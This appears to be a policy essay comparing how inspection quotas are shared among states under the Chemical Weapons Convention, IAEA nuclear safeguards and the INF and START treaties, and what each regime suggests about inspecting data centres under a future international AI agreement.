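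China was making this complaint before the present shortage of unvisited plants. Its *Position Paper* (2008) described OCPFs as the lowest-risk class and their geographical distribution as "extremely uneven". China asked members to take both points into account when setting the number of OCPF inspections, and insisted that any change to site selection should have everyone's consent.

The timing suggests that China's grievance was about the selection method. The OPCW had recently dropped the equal-odds lottery, which had suited China well, and members had not agreed on its replacement. Requiring consensus would have given China a veto over the next such change.

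By 2023 China was making a more technical argument. It cited an OPCW assessment that OCPF inspections would reach a "tipping point" within five to eight years, when only 30 states would have unvisited sites, down from 50. China warned that this would worsen the geographical imbalance.

China's main proposal was to treat an OCPF as uninspected again once a certain time had passed since its first inspection, though China did not name a period. Plants in small countries would then return to the pools that receive most of the inspections.

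A simplified example shows how much this could change. Suppose pool A contains 350 sites in one very large state and 100 in each of three others, and that the OPCW makes 93 inspections from the pool, about the pool's share at the 2024 level. On geographical points alone, the largest state would receive 34 inspections, which the cap would reduce to 20. Now suppose 20 small states, each with ten plants last visited long ago, return to the lottery and each place three plants in pool A.

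| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical points, largest state | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Geographical points, three other large states together | 18 | 18 |
| Geographical points, 20 small states together | 0 | 37.3 |
| Largest state's share of points | 37% | 16% |
| Inspections due in the largest state, before the cap | 34 | 15 |
| Inspections due in the small states | 0 | 53 |

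The largest state would no longer be certain to reach the cap, though it might still receive nearly 20 inspections because the other pools and Schedule 3 sites would add some. The larger effect is on detection, because more than half of the pool's inspections would go to plants that inspectors had already visited, while about a thousand plants in the largest state had never had a visit.

There is a reasonable case for reinspecting plants. A plant last inspected in 2005 may have new owners and new equipment, and a government that knows inspectors won't return has little to fear from them. But the paper's legal argument is weak because it relies on the eight-year guideline of 2011, which concerns countries and sets no deadline for individual plants. China also called equitable geographical distribution the "primary" factor in choosing OCPFs, though the treaty lists it as only one of three.

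The request about Schedule 2 may be worth more to Chinese companies. Entry 2B04 on that schedule covers a family of phosphorus compounds, including some flame retardants. Demand for these retardants has grown because customers are abandoning older ones for health and environmental reasons. Sites handling 2B04 chemicals now make up 60% to 70% of declared Schedule 2 facilities, and China wants the OPCW to reassess their risk and reinspect them less often.

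This is a fair point about risk, since the drafters of Schedule 2 had in mind chemicals that nobody makes in large commercial quantities. Acting on it would also reduce inspections in the one large class that the cap does not cover. The OPCW has instead increased its Schedule 2 inspections, from 42 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, while its OCPF inspections fell from 137 to 130. The total stayed at 200, but because Schedule 2 inspections take longer, the shift would add about 70 inspector-days at the 2024 averages.

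Several of China's other requests concern how inspectors conduct inspections on site. It wants simpler procedures for trips that combine two inspections, less discretion for inspectors in judging what they find, and a better way to settle disagreements so that production can continue. It also wants inspectors to reserve on-site chemical analysis for the riskier Schedule 2 plants. None of these requests would keep inspectors out, and China has made their work easier by publishing a catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals, cross-checked with the OPCW, to help companies work out what they have to declare.

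### The dispute over 210 or 241 inspections

The most recent argument has been about the worldwide number of inspections. In November 2025 member states approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would restore the level of 2015 to 2019 (OPCW budget decision, 2025). But they approved the 2027 budget only provisionally and agreed to review the organisation's finances again during 2026.

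India had objected to the lower figure a month earlier. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement on the draft budget, India argued that the OPCW could afford 241 inspections in 2026 without a nominal budget increase. Members had agreed on that number in 2023, and India wanted them to keep to it. When they approved 210 anyway, India accepted the budget and proposed, in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, paying for the 2027 inspections with money left over from 2024, such as contributions that had arrived too late to spend.

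In March 2026, Britain also supported a return to 241 inspections (Rampling, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

The sums involved look small. The budget allocates €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and €34.2 million in 2027, an increase of 3% for 15% more inspections. Even if the whole increase were spent on the 31 extra visits, it would come to about €31,000 each.

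If the OPCW went from the 200 inspections of 2025 back to 241, China would probably receive few of the extra ones. The OPCW made its past cuts entirely in the two capped classes, so it would presumably add inspections there, and China seems to be at or near its cap. China's share of the world total would fall from about 14% to 12%, but the number of inspections it receives would not. The extra inspections would go to states with room under their caps, which may include India and Britain themselves. A government that argues for 241 is therefore accepting at least the risk of more inspections at home.

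States have found it harder to agree on changing how inspections are distributed than on changing the total number. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, told a United Nations committee that China was taking part in a reform to make inspections more "efficient, balanced and sustainable", and China's delegation at the OPCW repeated the point almost word for word the following March. Morocco's ambassador led informal talks on industry issues over the same winter and reported on them to the March session. In the opening statement to that session, the director-general discussed the number of inspections and the obstacles to carrying them out, but did not mention a new way of sharing them between states.

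He warned that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several member states might prevent the OPCW from completing the 210 inspections planned for 2026. At that point it had completed 45 inspections in ten weeks, slightly ahead of the pace needed for 210 a year.

Money has since become the main problem. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's index, *OPCW institutional documents*, lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on the draft budget for 2027. Even if the Council kept the figure of 241, the OPCW would struggle to pay for it. By late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget, about €21 million, largely because of unpaid American dues. That is more than 60% of the money for verification. Deutsch reported that the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, called the situation "precarious". Cutting inspections by a quarter would reduce them from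 210 to about 158, roughly the level of 2022, although the OPCW could protect inspections and cut something else. It was already considering a pause in its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

So the country that pays a large share of the costs can reduce inspections everywhere by not paying, whatever its reasons. China has argued for 18 years about how inspections are distributed, but this has had no comparable effect on the number of inspectors sent.

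### American companies before ratification

The major American chemical companies had the most to lose from inspections, but they supported the treaty. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, found that they considered a ban on chemical weapons worth some extra regulation. They also had a commercial interest in the treaty, because it might eventually lead the United States to loosen its controls on chemical exports to other members.

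American chemical companies worried mainly about industrial espionage. The multinational inspection teams would include people from America's political adversaries and from countries whose companies competed with American ones. An inspector looking for nerve agents might also learn how a company kept its production costs low.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the danger to companies' secrets was real but manageable. The likely loss depended on how often inspectors visited a site, what they already knew and wanted to find out, and whether anyone would pay well for the information. Competitors had many other ways to steal secrets, so inspections might add only slightly to the threat. Companies could cover sensitive equipment, and the treaty gave them advance notice and limited the length of each visit. The office advised the government to rehearse with mock inspections at commercial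 plants.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI. Covering equipment works when the secret is the shape or arrangement of a machine. At a data centre, an inspector would need to learn something about the computation, which is close to what the company most wants to hide. The study's point about frequency does apply, because an AI company inspected every year has more to fear than a chemical company that may wait decades for its second inspection.

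Companies also worried about costs, which they suspected officials had underestimated. The paperwork would add little to what large manufacturers already did but would burden small ones more, and some of those might not know that the treaty applied to them. Companies also wanted the government to compensate them if an international inspector leaked a secret, which it had no obligation to do.

The hardest problem was that the US Constitution protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches, so a company might go to court to keep foreign inspectors out. The study warned that such cases could delay the treaty and seriously embarrass the government. It left the solution to the law that Congress would have to pass.

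### The limits in American law

The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 and attached 28 conditions. One forbids sending samples that inspectors collect in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Congress repeated the ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and also allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

The act also dealt with the constitutional problem by letting officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant if a company does not consent to a routine inspection. This kind of warrant requires less evidence than a criminal search warrant. The solution seems sensible and weakens the treaty very little, since the inspectors still get in.

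The ban on exporting samples does more harm. It rarely affects routine inspections, because inspectors seldom take samples, but it would matter in a serious dispute, when other governments would want a laboratory outside the United States to confirm the result. In Syria, for example, the OPCW sends the samples its teams collect to laboratories it has designated in advance. If the samples were American, other members would have to trust an analysis done on the territory of the state under suspicion.

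The president's power to refuse an inspection is the most serious of these limits, because the treaty gives no member that right. A refusal would breach the treaty but be legal under US law. The power could weaken the treaty even if no president used it, because any other member could cite the American example and pass the same law.

China did not ask for a similar right to refuse inspections in its position papers of 2008 and 2023. It tried to influence how many inspectors would come and which sites they would choose, but accepted that the OPCW would decide. It might be less accommodating in an AI agreement. The chemical treaty has nearly 200 members, so one exemption leaves most of the system intact. If the United States could refuse an inspection of its data centres, inspectors would need the president's permission to examine about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and it is hard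 to imagine China agreeing to that without the same right.

American plants have had fewer inspections than Chinese ones. China was the first country to receive 500 inspections at civilian sites. But the United States had to destroy its huge stockpile of chemical weapons under international supervision, a burden China did not have. OPCW inspectors made their last planned visit to the Blue Grass destruction plant in October 2025 to check the disposal of leftover weapon parts.

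### Complaints without threats to leave

China did not threaten to withdraw in any of its statements between 2008 and 2026. The white paper presents the large number of inspections in China as proof that the country keeps its promises, and Shen, after citing the figure of 540, offered to draw on that experience to help reform the system. Having publicised its inspections in this way, China would find it awkward to withdraw because there were too many.

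The cap probably makes this attitude easier to maintain. China can complain about imbalance knowing that its industry could double in size without raising its maximum number of OCPF inspections. Its experience is therefore weak evidence that a state will tolerate a heavy burden, because the burden was light as measured by the share of sites visited.

In the American debate over whether to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, Russia's behaviour mattered more than the number of inspections. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment described it as an open question whether the United States would ratify if Russia did not. The United States ratified first, in April 1997, and Russia followed in November.

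## Nuclear safeguards, where nuclear-armed states are inspected least

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country with a larger chemical industry receives more inspectors, up to a cap. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, by contrast requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons but not in the five states it recognises as nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

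Safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify whether a state has moved uranium or plutonium from civilian use into weapons. They include audits of records, measurements of nuclear material, seals, cameras and visits by inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to make nuclear weapons, so an inspector at one of their power stations has little to discover.

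### What the industrial countries objected to

During the negotiations of the 1960s, the loudest complaints about inspection came from American allies. West Germany, Japan and Italy had growing nuclear industries and were being asked to give up nuclear weapons for good. Goldschmidt, who chaired the IAEA's board, recounts in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that they feared inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also feared competition from companies in the nuclear-armed states, which would escape inspection and could profit from military research. Goldschmidt calls the inspection clause one of the hardest for these countries to accept.

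A declassified history released by the U.S. Department of State records what Japanese and Italian diplomats told American officials in September 1967. Japan's ambassador complained that his country's industry disliked the existing inspection rules and that the Soviet draft would let Moscow demand inspection of every facility. He wanted inspectors to check only the flow of nuclear material. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian official, argued that Italy's constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also worried that France would escape inspection and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours, but an American official doubted this.

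German diplomats disagreed about how serious the espionage risk was. An Australian cable, *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, reports that one German official contradicted his ambassador's claim that espionage was no longer an issue.

The European allies also resisted because Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, already inspected their plants. They wanted the IAEA only to verify Euratom's work, which the Soviet Union dismissed as "self-inspection". According to Goldschmidt, Moscow's main aim in the negotiation was to check that West Germany had no bomb. A compromise let the IAEA work through Euratom's system but draw its own conclusions.

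Equal inspection was not a realistic option, because the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors to its own plants and the Americans thought that insisting would block the treaty. Some American officials also disliked the unequal arrangement. In December 1967 one of them, Philip Farley, proposed replacing the inspection article with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He thought the article added a discriminatory element to the treaty in return for only "marginal additional assurance", since inspectors would see only declared sites. The US arms control agency replied that neighbours needed the inspections to trust each other, and that Egypt, for example, would go on suspecting Israel unless somebody inspected Israeli facilities.

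### Johnson's offer

On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". He said the United States was not asking other countries to accept "safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Britain made a similar offer two days later. Carter (1978) explained in *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement on Nuclear Safeguards* that the purpose was to show that inspections would put no country at a commercial disadvantage.

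The allies welcomed it. Willy Brandt, West Germany's foreign minister, called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". But at a NATO meeting on 6 December, West Germany still asked for assurances that safeguards would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory, and Italy had reservations about every draft under discussion.

DTIRP, a US Defense Department programme that prepares sites for treaty inspections, describes the American and British offers as instrumental in winning over the major industrial states. The State Department history partly supports this. In September, Canada's representative had said his country would reconsider its objections to discrimination if the United States and Britain publicly accepted safeguards on their peaceful activities. The evidence is weaker for West Germany. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer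 World* reports that Bonn remained undecided for months after the negotiations ended, despite special American assurances. West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty only in 1975, and Japan in 1976.

Goldschmidt regards the offers as mainly psychological. The two governments alone would decide which plants to exclude, and he compares them to a traveller who may choose which suitcase customs officers open. He also doubted that the IAEA would spend much on visits with no practical value.

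The American promise took just over 13 years to become a working agreement. Presidents Nixon and Ford repeated the promise, and President Carter sent the agreement to the Senate in 1978. It came into force in 1980.

The Soviet Union, which had said in 1967 that it would never do the same, admitted its first inspectors in 1985. That September, China announced that it too would open some civilian plants. The Los Angeles Times, in *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*, reported that the announcement surprised the other delegations at the IAEA's annual conference. China was the last of the five to make this offer, and it signed its agreement in 1988.

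### How a voluntary offer works

Under a voluntary offer agreement, a nuclear-armed state gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA decides which of them, if any, to inspect. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, nominates each new plant for the list. According to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, federal agencies then remove any plant with direct national security significance, Congress reviews the list, and the State Department sends it to the IAEA.

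The IAEA can then choose a plant for full safeguards, which include inspections, or only ask it to report its nuclear material. If the plant is chosen for inspection, the operator describes in detail the building and how material moves through it, then negotiates the arrangements for that site with the government and the IAEA. According to NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, an NRC employee accompanies the inspectors, and the government may protect anything it considers sensitive. The operator must still make a reasonable effort to let inspectors collect the data they need some other way. This is a form of managed access, and AI companies would probably want something like it.

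The host state can also change its mind about what is under safeguards. The United States may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate", and nuclear-armed states may withdraw material. The IAEA allows for such withdrawals in its yearly conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the IAEA found that material at selected facilities in the five states had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as the agreements permit.

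Hibbs (2013) notes in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* that the American and British agreements cover nearly all civilian plants in principle, while the French, Russian and Chinese ones are narrower. China often puts a plant on its safeguards list because a foreign supplier has requested it. Law.asia's *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards* explains that the buyer and the Chinese authorities must agree to the request, and that suppliers seldom make one except for the more sensitive items.

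### How many sites inspectors visit

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities on the state's list | close to 300 (2020) | 30 (2026) |
| Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2022 | 1 | 2 |
| Safeguarded facilities as a share of the list | about 0.3% | about 7% |

China's list comes from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), and the 2022 figures come from Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). The two Chinese facilities were a power reactor and a uranium enrichment plant. China's percentage is higher mostly because its list is shorter. China has roughly 60 power reactors, so a list of 30 facilities of every kind must leave many out, even if several reactors count as one facility.

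The five nuclear-armed states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty together had ten facilities under safeguards in 2022, less than 1% of the more than 1,300 that the IAEA inspects or monitors worldwide. India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty, had 16 because it agreed separately to inspections of the plants it designates as civilian.

The IAEA used to inspect more of American industry. White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* counts 209 inspections at 14 facilities between 1981 and 1990, including six nuclear power stations and six fuel plants. From 1994 the IAEA carried out more than 600 inspections at five sites holding uranium or plutonium that the United States no longer needed for weapons. About three-quarters of the inspections in the two periods were at these five sites. By 2020 the IAEA was inspecting only one American facility, a plutonium store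 in South Carolina, while four commercial plants only sent in reports.

Johnson made the offer to show that American companies would face the same inspections as their foreign competitors. Forty years after the agreement came into force, no American commercial plant was under inspection. The visits to surplus weapons material instead let the United States prove that it was not putting the material back into bombs.

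Money is the main reason for the low numbers. Hibbs reports that the IAEA under Mohamed ElBaradei, who led it until 2009, would add inspections in nuclear-armed states only if they brought a specific benefit or a member paid for them. The United States paid for inspectors to watch it dilute weapons-grade uranium. Russia had required safeguards on an enrichment plant it supplied to China, and some commercial customers required them on plutonium in Britain and France.

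In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory, an American research centre, estimated that inspecting all the nuclear material in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 inspector-days a year at about 875 locations, or 40 days per location. The IAEA was then using 8,200 inspector-days a year for the whole world. If the new work had been added to the old, these eight states would have received about 80% of all inspection effort.

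### The burden on Japan, Germany and Canada

Because the nuclear-armed states were nearly exempt, inspectors spent most of their time in the few other countries with large nuclear industries. Estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s usually put Japan, West Germany and Canada together at well over half of all inspection effort. A more exact figure is hard to find because the IAEA restricts its detailed annual reports to official use. If the share was still above half in the mid-1990s, the three countries received more than 4,100 of the 8,200 inspector-days.

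Inspection effort depended on the amount and type of nuclear material, and Japan, West Germany and Canada all had a lot of it, though none was a leading suspect. Japan and West Germany handled plutonium, which can be used in a bomb fairly directly. Canada's reactors take in new fuel while running, so inspectors cannot rely on checking the fuel during a yearly shutdown.

The IAEA's standard 1971 agreement with states that don't have nuclear weapons limits routine inspections at each facility but sets no limit for the country as a whole. The maximum for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant handling plutonium, it is 30 × √*E* inspector-days a year, where *E* is roughly the number of kilograms the plant holds or the number it processes in a year, whichever is greater. The maximum for such a plant may not be set below 450 inspector-days.

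A hypothetical country with 50 reactors and one plant processing 2,500 kilograms of plutonium a year would have a maximum of 4,000 inspector-days, with 2,500 for the reactors and 1,500 for the plant. A country with five reactors and no such plant would have a maximum of 250. Inspectors normally used far less than the maximum, but the rule resembles a proportional quota because each new reactor raises the maximum by the same amount. For ordinary chemical plants, by contrast, a country's maximum stops rising after 340 sites.

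The distribution of inspections looked worse after 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. They had been carefully counting fuel in countries that nobody suspected, while Iraq, which had few declared facilities, worked on a bomb at sites they did not visit. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state reports more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors into more places.

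If the IAEA then finds no sign of hidden material, it can make fewer routine visits to declared plants under a plan designed for the state as a whole. This is called integrated safeguards. For example, the IAEA can check used reactor fuel once a year instead of every three months, with some unannounced visits in between. In a country with 50 reactors, going from four visits per reactor to one, plus one surprise visit to each of ten reactors, would cut the total from 200 to 60.

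Japan moved to the new system in 2004, and Canada and Germany followed over the next several years. These countries received fewer visits but had to disclose more about their research, manufacturing and sites, which could leave a company worried about secrets worse off.

Although safeguards took less effort in these countries, *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) records that the effort the IAEA needed to meet its legal obligations was still growing, even as two more states began integrated safeguards that year.

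Russia and some other states have objected to the wider changes in safeguards. Hibbs says they worried that the IAEA might extend its authority to states without full safeguards agreements, including the nuclear-armed ones. Russia therefore had an interest in preventing the reform from reducing its exemption.

### Why the inequality lasted

American security guarantees made it easier for West Germany, Japan and Italy to accept the treaty, because they could rely on a nuclear-armed ally without having nuclear weapons of their own. West Germany's long hesitation suggests that these guarantees were not enough by themselves.

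They also gained access to technology. Article IV of the treaty protects every member's right to civilian nuclear energy and promises cooperation. Goldschmidt considers this clause essential for West Germany, Japan and Italy, which would accept unequal military rights only if they had complete freedom in civilian industry. West Germany used the clause on the day the treaty came into force, signing an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium together, and it started a pilot plutonium plant the same year.

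A non-nuclear country that refused to join the treaty would have lost the political benefits of membership and still had to admit inspectors wherever it used imported fuel. Members may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear state, whether or not it has joined, unless the material is under safeguards. The Europeans were well aware that they depended on imported fuel, and in late 1967 Belgium was asking Washington for extra assurances about supply while it negotiated over inspections.

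The most heavily inspected states also have a say in how the system is run. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. Japan, Germany and Canada have regularly held these seats.

### How much resentment it left

Goldschmidt describes bitterness and resentment at a conference of non-nuclear states in Geneva in August 1968, after the great powers had pressed them hard to accept the treaty. The complaint has persisted. In 2010 the treaty's members called for wider safeguards in nuclear-armed states, though only under the voluntary agreements and "in the most economic and practical way possible". In June 2013 a member of the IAEA's board urged all five of these states to open more plants to inspection, particularly those for enrichment and for extracting plutonium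 from used fuel. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, was still demanding full safeguards for the five in 2023.

No state has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because of unequal inspections. North Korea, the only state to announce its withdrawal, did so in a dispute over its own weapons programme. The governments that refused to join in the 1960s had larger objections than unequal inspections. Indira Gandhi wanted India to keep the option of building a bomb because of China and Pakistan, and Brazil wanted to develop nuclear explosives for civilian uses such as excavation.

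Hibbs concludes that most non-nuclear states care far more about the slow pace of disarmament than about unequal inspections. He doubts that opening more plants in the five nuclear-armed states to inspection would win much support for other treaties. Consistent with this, neither the richer members nor the developing countries wanted to pay for the extra inspections that equal treatment would require.

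The treaty's recent review conferences, held roughly every five years, also fit his view. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) attributes the failures of the 2015 and 2022 conferences to disputes over disarmament and regional security. The 2026 conference also ended without an agreed document, on 22 May. According to *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the main safeguards topics in that conference's drafts were the IAEA's role, Iran, the Additional Protocol and attacks on nuclear facilities.

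Complaints about disarmament and inspection are hard to separate completely because both concern the privileges of the same five states. A government that mentions only disarmament may still resent the inspectors. The record shows, however, that countries that received protection and technology in return accepted inspections despite any such resentment.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NPT could exempt the leading powers because its inspections were meant to stop other countries from catching up with them. An agreement to limit the most advanced AI would have to restrain the leading powers too. The United States and China together received about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022, so exempting them would limit inspections to the remaining 18%, little of which is in large frontier clusters.

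Researchers have proposed AI agencies modelled on the IAEA, and some of its methods might transfer well. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of these methods, including hardware inventories, but leaves aside the legal agreements that determine which states must accept them. Those agreements matter because even a good method for counting chips is of little use if the country that owns most of them can decide which buildings to list.

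Voluntary offers would be particularly unsuitable for an AI agreement, because a government could leave its most important data centre off the list or remove it before a forbidden training run. They work tolerably for nuclear plants because the treaty does not depend on what inspectors find in the five exempt states. The national security exclusion might also cover a large share of frontier compute, since armed forces and intelligence agencies use the same kinds of models and chips as private companies.

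The NPT would be a closer model for an agreement in which the United States and China kept their lead and inspected everyone else. Inspectors would have few large sites to visit at first, but the number could grow as countries such as the United Arab Emirates build theirs. Those countries might ask for what West Germany and Japan received, including guaranteed access to the technology. A chip supplier could also demand inspections as a condition of sale, as Russia did when it supplied China with an enrichment plant.

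Neither the United States nor China could be compensated in this way for accepting inspections of its data centres. No other country can offer them military protection, and they already have the most advanced AI. The most valuable thing each could offer the other is access to its own sites.

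## Equal and proportional quotas in the missile and conventional forces treaties

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to open its missile bases to the other's inspectors. They chose equal quotas, so each side received the same number of short-notice visits a year, even though the Soviet Union had four times as many sites. Three years later NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, chose proportional quotas for their armies in Europe. Inspections under both systems have since ended, but no government gave the number of visits as its main reason for stopping them.

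### Equal visits to unequal sites

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to data in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the Soviet Union declared 1,752 of these missiles and the United States 859. The gap in sites was proportionally wider. Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), counts 130 Soviet sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 American sites in the United States and five Western European countries.

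Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The initial yearly quota was enough to visit 65% of the American sites but only 15% of the Soviet ones. Over the 13 years, the quotas allowed about six visits for every American site and 1.4 for every Soviet one. If inspectors had chosen sites at random, an American site would almost certainly have had at least one visit, while a Soviet site would have had a 78% chance of one.

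The visiting side picked the sites and named them only after its team had landed in the host country. The host then had nine hours to deliver up to ten inspectors to the site, where they could stay for 24 hours. This probably made a small quota more effective than it would be under the OPCW's lottery, because American officials could send a team to whichever base looked most suspicious in satellite images. Soviet officers at almost every base had to be ready for a visit, including the many that received none in a given year.

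Staying ready was expensive for hosts too. The United States kept escorts available for seven points of entry and military aircraft on call to fly Soviet teams to the sites they chose. Early estimates for American inspecting and hosting together were up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. A large part of the hosting cost came from the nine-hour deadline and the number of visits, so it would have been about the same with 15 sites or 60.

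The treaty combined an equal quota of short-notice visits with other inspections that depended on the number of sites each side had. Before the short-notice visits began, each side could inspect nearly all the other's sites to check its declarations, and it could return to each site after the host reported that missile work there had ended. With one visit of each type per site and 60 short-notice visits on each side, the Soviet side had to host roughly 320 inspections in the first three years and the American side roughly 120, not counting visits to watch the destruction of missiles. The Soviet Union therefore accepted a much heavier burden while it was disarming. The equal quota mattered most afterwards, when inspectors were mainly checking that banned missiles had not returned to empty bases.

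The equal quota matched an American demand, made from the beginning of the negotiations, that any agreement give both countries equal limits and rights. To protect allies, neither side could use more than half its yearly visits in any one country that hosted the other's missiles. West Germany, for example, would receive at most ten Soviet inspections in each of the first three years.

Each side used all 60 of the short-notice visits it could make by mid-1991. In January 1989, after about 150 inspections of all kinds, the head of the American inspection agency told a Latvian newspaper that the Soviet Union was carrying out the treaty "irreproachably". Each government had a reason to cooperate with visiting inspectors, because its own teams would soon need the same cooperation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the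 verification systems of this treaty or of the two later ones on long-range weapons. Those systems also used satellites and data exchanges, so equal quotas explain only part of their success.

### A permanent post on each side

The INF Treaty also let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one missile plant in the other, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in Russia, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 and was now assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had stages that looked alike from outside. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), the inspectors watched every truck that left the plant. They could also use X-ray equipment to look inside missile canisters.

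The United States had no comparable plant, so the treaty gave Soviet inspectors a post at Magna, Utah, outside a factory that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The two posts were equal in staff and duration, but the Americans learned far more from theirs because they were checking the output of a working assembly line, while the Soviet team was mostly confirming that an old production line had not restarted.

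The treaty also linked the two posts. After the second year, both countries would lose the right to a post if neither had assembled a missile of the relevant kind for 12 months. Soviet inspectors could therefore stay in Utah as long as Votkinsk kept assembling such missiles. The United States hosted them mainly to secure its own access to Votkinsk.

A similar exchange on AI might cover one large data centre in each country. Both governments could call it equal even though the American site would probably be far larger.

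Another right under the INF Treaty was formally equal but mainly useful to the Americans. The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and American officials worried that it might hide an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a closed canister and compare them with a reference reading. If the two readings differed by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened.

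The neutron test was an early form of managed access. It showed inspectors whether there was one warhead or three, which was all they needed to know under the treaty, and revealed little else about the weapon. Inspectors would want a similar test at a data centre, such as one that distinguishes a large training run from ordinary use without exposing the model.

### New START's 18 inspections

The later treaties on long-range nuclear weapons kept the equal quota. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed each side 28 short-notice inspections a year. New START, in force from February 2011, allowed 18. *Verification of New START*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, says the number fell because Russia had far fewer facilities than the Soviet Union and because a single visit could now do work that had previously taken two.

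New START divided the visits by type. The figures for visits made come from the table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* and run to October 2012, about eight months into the treaty's second year.

| | Type One | Type Two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places inspected | Bases for missiles, submarines and bombers in service | Storage, repair, loading and training sites, and test ranges | |
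| Yearly visits allowed to each side | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Made by the United States | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Made by Russia | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The United States and Russia each made all 18 of their inspections in the first year of New START, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Neither side seems to have held back in the hope that the other would do the same.

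On a Type One visit, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

Russia had 35 sites under New START, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. START I had covered 70 sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The Federation of American Scientists gives "over two dozen" for the United States under START I. The table below uses 25 for both treaties, on the assumption that the number did not change, which may be slightly wrong.

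| Treaty | Yearly visits to each side | Soviet or Russian sites | Visits per 100 of these sites | American sites | Visits per 100 of these sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF, first three years | 20 | 130 | 15 | 31 | 65 |
| START I | 28 | 70 | 40 | about 25 | about 112 |
| New START | 18 | 35 | 51 | about 25 | about 72 |

The effect of equal quotas became less lopsided over time because the two countries' holdings became more alike. Under the INF Treaty, an American site could expect more than four times as many short-notice visits as a Soviet one. By New START, that ratio had fallen to about 1.4.

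Admiral Mullen, then the most senior American military officer, said that New START allowed almost twice as many inspections per site each year as START I. The number of visits allowed per 100 Russian sites rose from 40 to 51, or about 30%. The rate nearly doubles only if each Type One visit counts as two START I inspections. Counting that way is reasonable for measuring what inspectors learned, but a base still hosted only one team per visit.

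The negotiators handled differences between the two arsenals with special rules outside the quota. The United States, for example, had to show Russia once that its B-1 bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. It also had to show that four converted submarines could no longer launch ballistic missiles, and Russia could check the submarines up to six more times.

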